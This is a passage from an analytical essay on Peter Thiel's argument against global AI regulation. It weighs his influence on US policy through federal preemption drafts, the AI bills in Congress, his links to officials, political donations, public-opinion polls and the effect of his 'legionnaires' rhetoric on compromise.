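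In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. It would also have written existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

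In late October the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from Addicting Info, described a court fight over Colorado's law as the test case. California's law on large developers remained in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect in January 2027.

In this dispute, religious language came mostly from people who wanted to restrain AI. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican who defended the states' right to regulate, said in December 2025 that God had given rights to human beings but not to machines. The Southern Baptists and the pastors who wrote to Trump had already appealed to human dignity in their statements about AI. Supporters of preemption talked mostly about innovation, China and the cost of conflicting rules.

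David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a secular version of the charge that safety fears are a pretext. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that suited it, and blamed the company for much of the regulatory activity in the states. He has also said that he worries more about an AI future like Orwell's *1984* than one like *The Terminator*. Thiel similarly considers tyranny a greater danger than runaway machines. But Sacks was criticizing a company and state legislatures, while Thiel's argument is about world government.

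Federal preemption of state AI laws is hard to reconcile with a fear of central power. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that AI governance "must be local" in the same month that the White House was trying to stop Utah from passing its own law. He could answer that one light national rule leaves people freer than fifty heavy state ones. That may be true, but it addresses how strict the rules are rather than how centralized power is. Someone who mainly feared a single authority that no one could escape would see some value in letting states set their own rules, because developers and citizens could move from one state to another. Thiel praises this kind of exit when he talks about taxes.

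### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, compared them in an article, "The strongest AI bills yet". Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This was a large change for Trahan, whose June draft with Obernolte would have frozen such laws. A fourth bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further.

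| Proposal | Main feature | New authority |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
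| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Department of Artificial Intelligence |

All four would set up national authorities answerable to Congress and American courts. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to Thiel's description of people who want to stop a science, but it would give no power to anyone outside the United States. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican supporter, so the Democrats whom Thiel mocked in Nashville are not the only people alarmed about AI.

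Thiel might reply that a national regulator can become global in practice because other countries defer to it, as he says they do to the US Food and Drug Administration. Europe or Japan could well model their rules on a strict American licence. But those governments would have to choose to do so, and a company that failed to get the licence could still look for customers abroad. The bills also fall short of what supporters of a treaty want, since none would bind developers in China.

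### Thiel's connections to the government

Thiel has unusually good access to the people who make American AI policy. Mathews (2024) reports that Thiel introduced Vance to Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2021. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, says in a memo on who influences Vance's views on AI that Thiel also introduced Vance to Sacks that year. Sacks had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Fortune (2025) charts Thiel's connections in the Executive Office of the President and notes that Ken Howery, who launched Founders Fund with him, became Trump's nominee for ambassador to Denmark.

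Kratsios, the official whose warnings come closest to Thiel's secular argument, was Thiel's chief of staff before he joined the first Trump administration in 2017. He could have picked up the connection between safety and tyranny in those years, because Thiel had been writing about a false promise of "peace and security" since 2004.

This is the best circumstantial evidence that Thiel shaped the policy, but it falls well short of proof. Thiel may have hired Kratsios partly because they already agreed, and both belong to a circle of investors and officials who often say similar things to one another. Andreessen attacked the critics of technology in his 2023 manifesto without drawing on the book of Revelation. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that many technology leaders and investors tell stories about the future in which democratic regulation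 is obsolete. He analyses their statements but does not measure the statements' effect on policy. He also counts the philosophers who worry about humanity's long-term future among the opponents of regulation, whereas Thiel accuses them of wanting far too much of it.

The administration also had other reasons for its position. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* attributes the position to the government's wish to make American AI the world standard and its doubts about existential risk. A country that wants to sell its chips and models everywhere has an interest in avoiding a global regulator. Given these motives and Trump's long-standing dislike of international bodies, the administration would probably have given much the same speech at the UN even if Thiel had never mentioned the Antichrist.

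Commentators sometimes infer that the argument has influenced policy just because the two are similar. D'Ancona links Thiel's hostility to global rules with American pressure on other governments over technology policy, such as Trump's demand that Canada drop its tax on digital services. Prime Minister Mark Carney dropped the tax in 2025. But Trump had threatened France with tariffs over a similar tax in 2019, so he did not need Thiel's lectures to give him the idea.

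Even if Thiel does influence Vance directly, Vance might not move in the direction Thiel now wants. The Third Way memo quotes Thiel's older remark that "crypto is libertarian; AI is communist", by which he meant that AI favours central control. A politician who took that seriously would have a reason to distrust AI as well as its regulators.

No official has publicly testified that Thiel argued for a particular sentence or decision, and no public draft shows such a change after a meeting with him. Either could show that he affected policy. Nor has anyone identified an official who favoured global rules for AI and changed his mind after hearing Thiel.

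### Political spending

Thiel could also influence AI policy with money. He spent heavily on Senate candidates in 2022, stayed out of the 2024 election, and gave more than $850,000 in 2025 to a committee that supports House Republicans. Briefly's *The gospel according to Peter Thiel*, an excerpt from a news article, says he is bankrolling Republican campaigns for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans disagree sharply about AI, so a general donation to the party shows little about what AI policy he wants from it.

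None of his reported donations is specifically for AI policy. His clearest recent gift on a single issue was $3 million in December 2025 to a Californian business group that was fighting a proposed tax on billionaires. That fits the part of his lectures about how hard it has become to hide one's money.

Other investors and companies have spent openly to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Lonsdale, who defended Thiel's lectures. Thiel is not among the founding backers it announced. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Lonsdale admires Thiel's argument and has spent money against AI regulation, but he also has commercial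 and political reasons to do so.

### Public opinion

Thiel's argument does not seem to have visibly turned the American public against AI regulation. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In November, the research site Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. It also cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

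A hostile opinion piece in WhoWhatWhy speculates, without evidence, that Thiel chose the Antichrist as a theme to win over Trump's voters, who care little about the fortunes of technology billionaires. If he had such a plan, the polls suggest it was failing, but they cannot measure his effect directly because nobody asked respondents whether they had heard of his lectures. Only a few hundred people attended each series, and most Americans who know the argument probably know it from unfriendly news reports.

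Thiel says that fear of catastrophe is widespread and that politicians will exploit it. The figures suggest that a great many Americans are indeed afraid. But so far they have demanded slower development and national rules, and people who want these may still oppose UN inspections of American data centres.

### What "legionnaires" could do to the debate

Thiel's argument might affect policy even without persuading anyone in government, by making the two sides less willing to bargain. Fortune argues that he has spent decades building an alliance between Silicon Valley libertarians and conservative Christians, and that the word "legionnaires" turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one. The label has also spread beyond the three people he named, for example in the opening sentence of The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025).

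People can usually settle disputes about regulation by compromising. A developer that objects to monthly inspections may accept yearly ones, and a legislator may exempt small companies. Compromise is much harder if one side thinks the other is serving the enemy of God, because it will see even limited inspections as a step towards tyranny. One commentator in The Week's digest warns that compromise with "Satanic agents" comes to look like "complicity", and that violence can begin to seem holy. The people accused of serving God's enemy may also stop listening, including to Thiel's reasonable point that emergency powers tend to last.

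If some believers came to regard resistance to AI treaties as a religious duty, offering them exemptions or economic benefits could make them angrier, while a sincere promise never to build a world police force might help. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports comparable effects in surveys of Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about possible peace deals. Among people who treated land or the right of return as sacred, adding a material benefit such as money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession by the other side, such as giving up something it also held sacred, reduced both.

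That extrapolates from a territorial conflict in which people had been killing each other for decades. No known study has tested whether Thiel's label makes anyone less willing to compromise on AI, and no documented negotiation over an AI law or treaty has failed because of it. Some events since the San Francisco lectures suggest that people are still willing to compromise. A Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act, and Musk, who once ran PayPal with Thiel, publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down.
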